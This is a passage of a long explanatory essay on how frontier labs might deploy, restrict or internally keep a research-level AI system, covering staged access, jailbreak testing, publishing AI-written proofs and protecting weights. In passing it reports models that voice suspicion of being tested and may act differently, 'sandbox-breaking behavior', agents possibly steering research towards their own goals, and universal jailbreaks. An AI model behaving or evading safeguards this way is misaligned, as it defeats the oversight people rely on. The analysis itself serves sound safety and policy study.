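# What an AI lab should do with a system that matches top human researchers

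## The decision a lab faces and how near it is

Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They already use their own models to help build the next ones. If that practice keeps growing, a lab may develop a research-level system, meaning an AI system that does the work of top human researchers and engineers, including building better AI. Its leaders would then have to decide what to do with the system.

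The decision comes in parts:

- Who may use the system. This could be anyone with an account, a vetted set of outside organisations, the lab's own staff, or only a handful of them.
- What they may use it for. A lab could allow safety research, say, and forbid work on the next model.
- Whom the lab tells, and how much. In 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, examine its internal research, and then redacted much of the published report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026): the details were commercially sensitive, and they might have given others a roadmap for going faster.
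- Whether to train a stronger system, how soon, and with how much help from this one.

These questions are hard to settle one at a time. If a lab lets the system write the code for its next training run, it has partly answered the last question, whatever it says publicly. A lab that keeps the system to itself has also partly decided whom to tell, since outsiders mostly learn what a model can do by using it.

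*What AI companies should do*, a post from AI Lab Watch's newsletter on the safety practices of AI companies, calls for a plan that looks further ahead, covering how the lab will use the system, what AI it will develop afterwards, what governments and other labs will be doing in the meantime, and where things will stand at the end if all goes well. The post rejects the plan of solving AI safety completely and then handing matters over to a democratic process, because solving safety will probably take years after far stronger systems come within reach. During those years, somebody else will, by default, build such a system without good reason to think it safe.

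### How it differs from a product launch

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. A company that trains a research-level system can therefore run as many copies as its computers allow, whereas hiring a brilliant researcher adds only one. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic counted roughly 30,000 agents doing research and engineering inside the company as of August. An agent is a model that works on its own for a while, running code, reading the results and deciding on the next step, whereas a chatbot answers and waits. Those agents were not research-level systems, and a stronger model may need more computing power per copy, but a company could multiply it in the same way.

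Because the system can be copied, its theft would also be worse than ordinary industrial espionage. A rival who steals a research-level system also gets the engineering skill needed to use it, which a stolen design doesn't provide. AI Lab Watch points out that the thief would soon have still more powerful AI, because the system speeds up AI research. It adds that the lab that lost the weights could no longer slow down on its own without losing its lead.

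OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. Anyone trying to check all of it would have about three days of agent work to read for each day of their own. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, envisions much more than this. According to a summary of *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026), he has spoken of "a whole research lab in a data center", with systems that work indefinitely.

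The largest difference is that the system can help build its successor, while an ordinary product improves only when engineers work on it. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of making their successors more capable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) uses the term only for the far end of that process, where a system designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Calling that end point full recursive self-improvement is clearer, because the partial kind has already begun.

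*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives two reasons to worry about automating AI research, even well before the automation is complete. People would understand less of the research, because more of it would happen in forms they cannot easily read and they would have less time to review it. They would also have less time to notice a new danger and react. Developers may dislike both effects and still automate as fast as they can, because their competitors will.

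Most of a product's risk begins when customers get it, but the first user of a research-level system, and possibly the heaviest, is the lab itself. Internal deployment means using a model inside the company that built it, whether or not outsiders also have access, and it can go on for months without a release. For example, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, and that the company had no plans to offer it to anyone else.

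Much therefore depends on alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals and values its developers intend, including when nobody is watching. A poorly aligned product gives its customers bad results, but a poorly aligned research-level system would also help train the next model. Several participants in the workshop raised the possibility, which Toner and colleagues note is speculative, that agents might redirect automated research towards their own goals.

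### Where people draw the line

People use several thresholds for "as good as the best researchers", and they lie quite far apart. The distance is easier to see if we divide the work between research engineers and research scientists, as Toner and colleagues do. Engineers write the code for experiments, watch the runs for crashes, fix bugs and build datasets. Scientists come up with hypotheses, design the experiments, make sense of odd results and decide which ideas get computing time. The jobs overlap in practice, but at the time of the workshop, AI systems seemed to provide most of their value in engineering.

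The lowest threshold is OpenAI's "automated research intern". According to The Information, Pachocki predicted in the autumn of 2025 that OpenAI would have intern-level systems by September 2026 and systems capable of more advanced research by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. It defined an intern as a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would keep an experienced person busy for several days. "Well-defined" is an important qualification, because it means that somebody else has already chosen the question and worked out what an answer would look like, which is most of a scientist's job.

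The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements, which also suggest what the intern could not do. Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. That is consistent with a definition that includes "under human direction", but four to eight hours is well short of a few days, and OpenAI found that more complex tasks needed more steering. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People set the research priorities, judged which results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy.

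OpenAI's second goal is still an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but the company has changed what it means by that. Toner and colleagues quote the October 2025 version of the goal as a "true automated AI researcher". The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* describes this as a system that would do research fully autonomously. In a 2026 blog post, Pachocki and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote instead that by March 2028 a "significant fraction" of the company's research might come from AI systems working "in tandem with our own researchers". They called automating everything unfulfilling and dangerous, and said that people's long-term job would be deciding what is worth doing. The Decoder leaves open whether OpenAI had technical or social reasons for the change.

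By September, OpenAI's stated goal was an automated researcher that works "under human supervision", though Fortune (2026) still described a system that could set its own research questions. The two descriptions are compatible if the supervisors keep a veto. Even so, OpenAI could announce success in March 2028 with a system that would not have met its original goal.

AI Lab Watch sets a much higher bar. It uses the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) for "AI that can obsolete top human scientists". To meet this bar, a system must do more than work alongside those scientists. It must leave them with little to add, even in choosing what to work on.

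Other thresholds concern how fast research moves, regardless of who does it. Anthropic has one in its safety framework, the published policy that sets out which capabilities trigger which safeguards. It calls for further measures once the company sees or expects AI to speed up progress to the equivalent of double a baseline rate. Events in November 2026 illustrate how a system can meet this threshold without meeting others. In a stock-market filing dated 2 November, Anthropic warned that it might be getting close. In the version of 10 November, it treated the threshold as reached, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026), a Romanian article that draws on Gizmodo. The article found no evidence that Anthropic had a system able to improve itself autonomously.

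METR's investigation, published between those two dates, explains how both can be true. It found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with human researchers still in control and AI working largely as their assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Agents can speed up research by taking over coding, debugging and monitoring, even if they aren't good at deciding what to try next, because people can spend the hours they save on those decisions. According to McCandlish's summary of the report, METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The models therefore passed on speed but not on autonomy. They would also fail AI Lab Watch's test, because a lab would lose a great deal without its best scientists.

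The choice of threshold matters because a lab's duties depend on it. AI Lab Watch calls for outside scrutiny before AI meets its definition of AGI. It wants labs to submit their risk assessments and deployment plans to external auditors by the time AI can triple the rate of research and development. It also wants labs to be able to protect their weights against the most capable states before theft would be very bad, which it thought might plausibly be as early as 2027. A lab that waited until its scientists were obsolete would by then have spent years answering most of the questions at the head of this section by habit, without much discussion.

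### Where things stood in late 2026

OpenAI had claimed to have the intern, but neither it nor Anthropic claimed full automation. By Anthropic's own count, Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development in August, up from none in February. Huamani explains that "leading" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. Google was vaguer. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan and hostile piece, quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick speaking in September of "early signs of recursive self-improvement". It also reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay of 30 November that today's AI could not build its successor without human involvement but might be able to in the near future.

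Pachocki expected something similar. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, from November, he recalled that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and that groundbreaking results began to arrive once it upgraded to a stronger model. He thought the same could happen in research on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict a huge body of text. People have missed simple insights there for years too, and he thought a rapid series of advances was conceivable "as soon as 2027". He said AI had already made meaningful contributions to the design of OpenAI's most recent models. But he acknowledged that the analogy is imperfect, because deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does, and experiments take computing power and time however clever the idea. Although he heads the programme,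 he also described full recursive self-improvement without human oversight as a state to avoid.

Not everyone expects the trend to continue. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, participants with strong views tended to fall into two groups. One expected rapid progress to very high degrees of automation, and the other expected slower progress and an early plateau. The groups start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data might not settle their disagreement. The 2026 figures, which came after the workshop, fit the first group's view better so far, but they don't rule out a plateau.

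Outsiders also cannot try the models that matter most. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October 2026, and had released none of them when METR reported in November. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's published chart of pretraining progress puts its next internal model a further step beyond GPT-6.2. Business Today's *Stop training new models*, which relays an Axios report based on unnamed insiders, describes the unreleased models at both companies as "far more capable" than the public ones.

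The size of the gap between internal and public models is less certain than its existence. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not plan to release. It described Model 2 as a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks, but a smaller jump than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. Still, anyone who looks only at public models will probably overestimate how far away a research-level system is.

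People have given six main answers to what a lab should do at that point. The lab can release the system in stages, starting with vetted users, or keep it inside the company and release only what it produces. It can slow down or stop until safety work catches up. It can use the system to build a trustworthy successor and then hand decisions over to it. It can involve governments in the decision, or it can commit in advance to what it will do and let outsiders check. Few people propose only one of these. AI Lab Watch, for example, combines a trustworthy successor with government enforcement and external auditors.

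## Release in stages, starting with vetted users

Staged access means opening a model to successively larger groups of users, with conditions at each stage. A lab might start with a few dozen companies it selects, then add professionals who apply and pass a check, and finally open the model to anyone with an account. At each stage, the lab can watch how people use the model and fix problems before admitting more users.

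OpenAI tried an early staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs of text. It worried about fake news and spam, so in February it published only a small version. It released larger versions over the next nine months and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It could not undo the full release, because anyone could now download the weights. In 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane proposed an alternative that he called "structured access". The developer keeps the weights on its own computers and lets people use the model through an interface, so the developer can set rules, keep records and cut off a user. Nearly all the staged releases of 2026 work this way.

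### The case for release

The most practical argument concerns computer security. A model that is good at finding flaws in software helps both people who want to fix them and people who want to exploit them. If other developers will soon have equally good models, and some will release them carelessly, the people who maintain the software need to search it first. Anthropic gave this reason for withholding Claude Mythos Preview from the public when it announced the model in April 2026. It expected such abilities to spread before long, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely" (quoted in Willison, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson made much the same point about that company's restricted models, saying that defenders need better tools sooner rather than later (TIME, quoted by the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg).

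On its own, this supports release to defenders but not to everyone. However, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations will probably need the most advanced security tools, and no lab can select that many by hand.

Release also shows a lab things that its tests miss. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* acknowledges that the company's automated audit gave it less visibility into very long tasks and settings where several agents work together, and customers use the models for both. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the next version more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real settings harder to predict. If a model behaves differently when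 it suspects a test, records of ordinary use become more valuable.

Customers will complain about needless refusals, but a lab has to look for harmful requests that get past its safeguards, because the criminals who make them will keep quiet. In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days so that it could spot new kinds of attack, including ones spread over many requests. Some business customers objected to the loss of privacy. Anthropic has since developed a system that stores the records on the customer's own cloud infrastructure, where by default the customer does any human review. Automatic monitoring continues, but Anthropic's staff will probably see less of what its models do.

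Restricting access also limits who benefits. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) expects access to advanced AI to become "a foundational utility", like electricity or clean water, and says adults should be able to use it on their own terms within broad bounds. This argument is stronger for a research-level system than for a chatbot, because a firm that kept one to itself would have a research staff that nobody else could hire. Sam Altman was blunter about Mythos, saying in remarks carried in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that fear-based marketing was probably the most effective way to justify keeping AI in the hands of a self-appointed trustworthy few. He was talking about a competitor, and OpenAI had itself restricted two models that month.

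### From chosen partners to open weights

In the narrowest form of staged access, the lab selects its partners. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners that received Mythos Preview, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, choosing those where a successful attack on their software could cause a catastrophe. All of them had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

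Under trusted access, professionals apply to the lab, and those who pass its vetting get abilities that it withholds from the public. OpenAI took this approach with GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug research that it announced on 16 April. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) names Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific among the first customers. Applicants had to be working to improve human health, doing legitimate research, and keeping strong security and governance controls. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says that buying a subscription does not grant access, and that even inside an eligible organisation only approved users can use the model.

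The need for these limits is harder to judge for a biology model than for a hacking model. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a company that makes synthetic DNA, told TIME that one can test a model's cyber abilities fairly directly by seeing whether it can break into existing systems. Biological research takes longer and has many more steps, so it is less clear that releasing GPT-Rosalind publicly would have led to harm.

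A lab can also let everyone use the model but restrict what it will do. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 on 23 April. The model refuses worrying cybersecurity requests unless the user has gone through the company's Trusted Access vetting. Labs usually combine several methods. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier labs, describes training the model to refuse, running separate systems that check requests and answers, and verifying who the user is. Each of these can fail. For instance, training a model to refuse changes how it behaves but doesn't remove the underlying ability.

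Anthropic went a step further in June and offered one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Classifiers (separate AI systems that look for misuse) check whether each Fable request concerns cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities. If it does, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity restrictions on Mythos 5 for its security partners.

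The company has since changed which uses it restricts. On 1 September, it let the public version, Fable 5.1, look for vulnerabilities but not write exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. It offered Mythos 5.1 through verification programmes for security teams and life scientists, at first only to a set of US organisations. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) dates the next pair to 9 November. Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. Outside the restricted fields, the public version performs almost as well as Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on one test of scientific research.

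OpenAI combined several of these forms for GPT-6 Astra. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), says the rollout began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations and would reach paying ChatGPT users and outside developers over the following days. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. OpenAI had by then rated Astra "Critical", the highest cybersecurity level in its safety framework. It later shelved the release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra with extra training for security work. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that it went first to selected customers of Daybreak Red, OpenAI's access tier for work such as authorised break-in tests, and that all approved customers in that tier would get it in the following weeks. International Business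 Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* adds that OpenAI checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do, and by default accepts programmatic requests only from approved networks.

Once a lab publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor users, change the rules or withdraw the model. Anyone with some skill can also train away the model's refusals, sometimes with only a few dozen examples. OpenAI published GPT-2's weights, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the weights of the restricted models of 2026.

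### How long the defenders' head start lasts

Mythos Preview allows a rough calculation, because a comparable rival followed it so closely. The head start depends on what one thinks attackers could get hold of, counting from Anthropic's announcement on 7 April:

- GPT-5.5 went public on 23 April, 16 days later. Transformer judged it about as capable as Mythos at carrying out a cyberattack, if slightly worse.
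- Anthropic released Fable 5, its own public version, on 9 June, after 63 days.
- Open-weight models have historically trailed the best closed ones by three to seven months, according to figures from the research institute Epoch AI that Vesti.bg relays. At that pace, one would match Mythos Preview between early July and early November.

The 16 days matter only if attackers can get past GPT-5.5's safeguards. If they can't, GPT-5.5 gives them little that they didn't have before, and they must wait for a model with no working safeguards. So the head start was between 16 days and seven months, depending mostly on how well a rival's safeguards held up, which Anthropic couldn't control. In June, Anthropic estimated that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, but GPT-5.5 had already shown that one competitor could have one much sooner.

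How much the extra time helps depends on how quickly defenders can fix the flaws they find, since finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until it is fixed. By 2 June, eight weeks after the announcement, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now verifying the flaws, telling the people responsible for the software, and patching it. Many partners use Mythos to write the patches too, which helps, but somebody still has to review them and get users to install them.

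A head start also wears off with each new model. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, worked with Anthropic throughout 2026. Its engineer Brian Grinstead told Anthropic that each round had left fewer and subtler bugs to find, but also that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1. In the same month, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity. Searching the browser with a spring model had evidently left flaws that an autumn model could find. Defenders would need early access to each new model for as long as models keep improving.

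It is unclear whether defenders are getting a head start. Since June, Anthropic has released the public and restricted versions of each model on the same day, so its vetted partners no longer get access earlier, but their version will do things the public one refuses to do. OpenAI released Astra to the public nine weeks before it gave GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers, although Axios reported in September that a small group of testers would have Astra's full cyber abilities. In both cases, the defenders' advantage now depends almost entirely on the safeguards on the public models.

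### Whether the safeguards hold

The main objection to staged release comes from evidence about safeguards. Before GPT-5.5 came out, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. A universal jailbreak is a way round a model's safeguards that works across a range of forbidden requests. According to Transformer, AISI then could not run the tests it needed to verify that the final version blocked the jailbreak.

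OpenAI replied that it had dealt with the problem, and that outside testers in its own campaigns had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) also describes the safeguards as the company's strongest to date. Even if these claims are true, blocking known jailbreaks doesn't show that new ones are hard to find, and AISI's experts had found one troublingly quickly. To address that concern, OpenAI would have needed to let AISI try again on the launch version.

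Outside a test, an attacker who spent six hours finding a jailbreak would also have to use it without attracting attention, since OpenAI monitors requests and bans suspicious accounts. Anthropic also relies on catching attackers. It thinks it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch people before they use one at scale. Fable 5 did better by this standard. An outside bug bounty, which pays people for reporting weaknesses, produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, though the AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards one in a brief initial session. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a similar improvement elsewhere. It found that vulnerabilities remain, but that for some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one of two models released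 six months apart as the other.

Vetting can also fail. In April, within weeks of the Mythos announcement, unauthorised users reportedly gained access to the model, which Anthropic meant for about 50 organisations. Adding partners brings in more defenders, but also more accounts and employees through which someone else might get in.

Release may even shorten the head start it is meant to provide. Rivals can train their own models on a stronger model's answers, a practice known as distillation, and then publish the result without safeguards. Vesti.bg notes that some open-weight developers have relied on data from leading closed models, so restricting access might slow those developers down if labs can enforce the restrictions. This is a reason to start with a small group, and it means that a lab planning a public release can't treat the open-weight lag as fixed.

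### Who gets in

Even if every safeguard worked, somebody would have to decide who counts as a legitimate user, and so far companies have mostly made that decision themselves. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told TIME that legitimate researchers are harder to define outside US institutions. The initial limits on Mythos 5.1 suggest she was right to worry. Access can be odd inside the United States too. In April, Transformer reported that the National Security Agency was using Mythos while CISA, the civilian agency responsible for cyber defence, reportedly had no access.

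The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that some security researchers find the limits on Daybreak Blue, the tier for defenders, too tight. Attackers can strip the refusals out of an open-weight model, while a defender who follows the rules has to use a model that keeps refusing to help. OpenAI has announced a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with few resources. That should help a water company that can't afford the model, but it will do less for a researcher whose problem is the refusals.

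Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, objects to companies making these decisions at all. He compares the issue to toxic chemicals in drinking water, where the government, not the polluter, sets the limit. Companies don't always make the final decision. During the summer, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under a US export-control directive, and restored it after the government agreed.

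Staged release would be harder to apply to AI research than to hacking or biology. The classifiers that Anthropic described for Fable 5 cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, but not AI research. A lab that released a research-level system under the same rules would give its competitors the ability that matters most on the first day. It could add AI research to the list, but much of that research is writing and debugging ordinary code, which is also what most paying customers want from the model. There is also no obvious group of defenders who could use early access to protect everyone else, as Mozilla can by patching Firefox. Outside alignment researchers come closest, and a lab could reasonably admit them first, but they can't fix a rival's system by studying this one.

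Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that some staff at both companies fear their newest internal models may be too dangerous to release at all, even in stages.

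## Keep the model inside the company and release only what it produces

A company that can't safely release its strongest model could still let the public benefit from it. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills reports in Axios that people at Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere in the field were debating in November 2026 whether to deploy future frontier models only internally. Outsiders might then get products for businesses, science or mathematics without access to the model's full capabilities. Neither company had formally decided to stop public releases (unwire.hk, *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出*, 2026).

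A lab could sell a product that runs on the strong model but accepts only certain kinds of request. This is close to staged access, because customers can still try to get around the limits with their prompts. The lab could instead use the strong model to train weaker ones and sell those. Or it could publish finished discoveries, such as a proof or the design of a drug, and let nobody outside the company send the model any input.

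### The case for keeping it inside

If a lab published only the model's discoveries, outsiders could not jailbreak the model because they could not send it requests. Staff could still misuse it, but the lab knows who they are and can log what they do.

Rivals would also have less to copy. Distilling a model requires a great many of its answers, and a few hundred finished papers are a poor substitute, especially if the lab leaves out the reasoning. Rivals would still learn that a problem is solvable, which may be enough to make them try. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that companies may cut back outside access for competitive gain. A lab could therefore choose this option for reasons that have little to do with safety.

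Keeping the model internal also gives the lab more time to make it safe. According to Mills, researchers have found no technical way to control the most advanced models, though some insiders think the problem is fixable. If they are right, they could work on it without customers who depend on the model and would object when the lab changed or withdrew it. But the lab's own engineers would come to depend on it too, and the extra time helps only if the lab uses it to work on safety. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits first. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and unreleased models had already caused serious incidents, including the July hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

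### Publishing results from an unreleased model

OpenAI tried this on a large scale on 6 October, when it published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unnamed internal model. They cover 372 groups of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The company also said it was working to release the model "responsibly", so it was not proposing to keep it internal permanently.

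About 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). People have to check the rest by reading them. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative acknowledged that OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification.

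Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the collection to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious, and worries most about the proofs with no Lean version.

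Even with a Lean proof, somebody must still confirm that the code proves the claimed result. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean code did not match the accompanying paper, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen still thinks the code contains a real solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

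The best-checked result comes from Anthropic. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician on its staff, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked with Claude on the proof, which is about 17 million lines of Lean. Mills reports that Alpöge used an unreleased research version of Claude. Alpöge's announcement did not name the version, as IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes.

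A day later the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of formal mathematics, declared full confidence in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes what they and others had checked:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and got the same raw proof.
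- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he proved is exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with their own formal proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

ilSoftware.it's *Una delle prove matematiche più importanti di sempre passa il controllo* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo compiled 175,187 Lean modules for a separate check. The joint statement certifies the Riemann hypothesis, but does not cover the more general version that Alpöge also claims to have proved.

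Mathematicians have hardly begun to understand the argument, which runs to more than 250,000 pages. The Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he was presenting it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". In late November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for a proof, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years. We can also learn little about the model from the checks. Alpöge says that he steered the research towards a promising approach and that Claude far outpaced him near the end, but nobody has independently confirmed how they divided the work.

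Proofs suit this kind of release unusually well, because outsiders can check one without trusting the lab or seeing the model. A proposed drug would still need trials. A new method for training AI would need expensive experiments, and the lab would probably keep it secret anyway. Even with a proof, the Lean community ran the independent checkers on an inert export, so that any malicious code hidden in Alpöge's files could not interfere. Ordinary software from an untrusted system is harder to handle safely, since the recipient has to run the code to use it.

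Outsiders also see only what the lab shows them. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which OpenAI says number in the thousands. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, which OpenAI set up in September, had urged companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind each result, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI released estimates of the computing power and ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but not the prompts or the model's name.

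OpenAI was more secretive later that month. On 26 October, it handled three results in different ways, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. It published a mathematical result for anyone to study, and a computer science result that it asked a group of experts to explain. But it gave the physics result, a claimed 1,147-page proof about the existence of Yang–Mills theory, only to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. That may spare everyone else a flawed paper, but until the release nobody outside the committee can check OpenAI's claim. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that the advisory group had recommended against giving selected people priority, because this leads to unequal access, borrowed reputation and biased selection.

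### What makes internal use different

Stix and colleagues describe three ways in which internal deployment can differ from a public release.

A model used inside the company may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the version customers get. Some of this is useful, since a researcher who studies dangerous behaviour needs a model that will show it.

Certain people in the company, and other AI systems running there, can also use the system in ways that no customer can. Stix and colleagues call this privileged access. An agent that writes training code, for example, may need access to the computers on which the company builds its next model.

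The report also describes privileged application, in which the company can use the system for its most valuable tasks, above all AI research. Researchers are the scarcest and most expensive people a lab employs, so automating their work brings a large return. It also creates what the report calls a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which the company furthest ahead is best placed to extend its lead.

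In 2025, Stix and colleagues acknowledged that outsiders knew very little about how companies used their systems internally. The two largest labs have since published figures on how much of their research is done by AI, which support the prediction about privileged application. Outsiders can learn much less from these figures about privileged access, such as how many people can use the strongest model without its usual safeguards.

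### Protecting the weights

None of these benefits would last if somebody stole the weights. If the lab had kept the model from everyone else, defenders would have nothing comparable to respond with.

AI Lab Watch uses the term "extreme security" for protection that would hold against the most capable states. Operating that way is expensive, and the post considers it unnecessary until AI can massively accelerate research. It therefore proposes that labs prepare now to adopt extreme security quickly, say within three months. Its examples of reasonable upper limits are $10 billion to set this up, $10 billion a year to run it, and a 75% slowdown in research, with no calculation behind them. A lab that could protect its weights only by nearly stopping research would not meet the standard.

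The slowdown would probably be harder for a lab to accept than the expense. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it went public in November, according to the Associated Press, and the setup and first year would take roughly a quarter of that. At a quarter of the normal speed, three months of research would take a year, so a lab with close competitors would be tempted to put the plan off.

The three-month target is also hard to meet because some of the work is physical. AI may be able to help with software security by the time a lab needs it, but it can't do much to speed up construction, so AI Lab Watch suggests starting with building or refitting data centres. Cheaper measures include requiring several people to approve any access to the weights, so that no single employee can copy them, and limiting how much data leaves the data centre.

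The proposal covers weights and code, but not necessarily research ideas. Protecting ideas as strictly would stop staff from talking to outsiders, and AI Lab Watch thinks this could make it harder for staff to think clearly. A rival might still catch up by learning how the lab built the model, without stealing it.

A simpler policy would be to promise not to build a very dangerous model until the lab can protect it. AI Lab Watch worries that an unprepared lab would then either break the promise or pause while less scrupulous companies raced ahead. Anthropic told Axios that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI now requires its frontier training environments to be cut off from the internet, according to unwire.hk. These steps don't show that either company could adopt extreme security in three months.

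### The concentration of power

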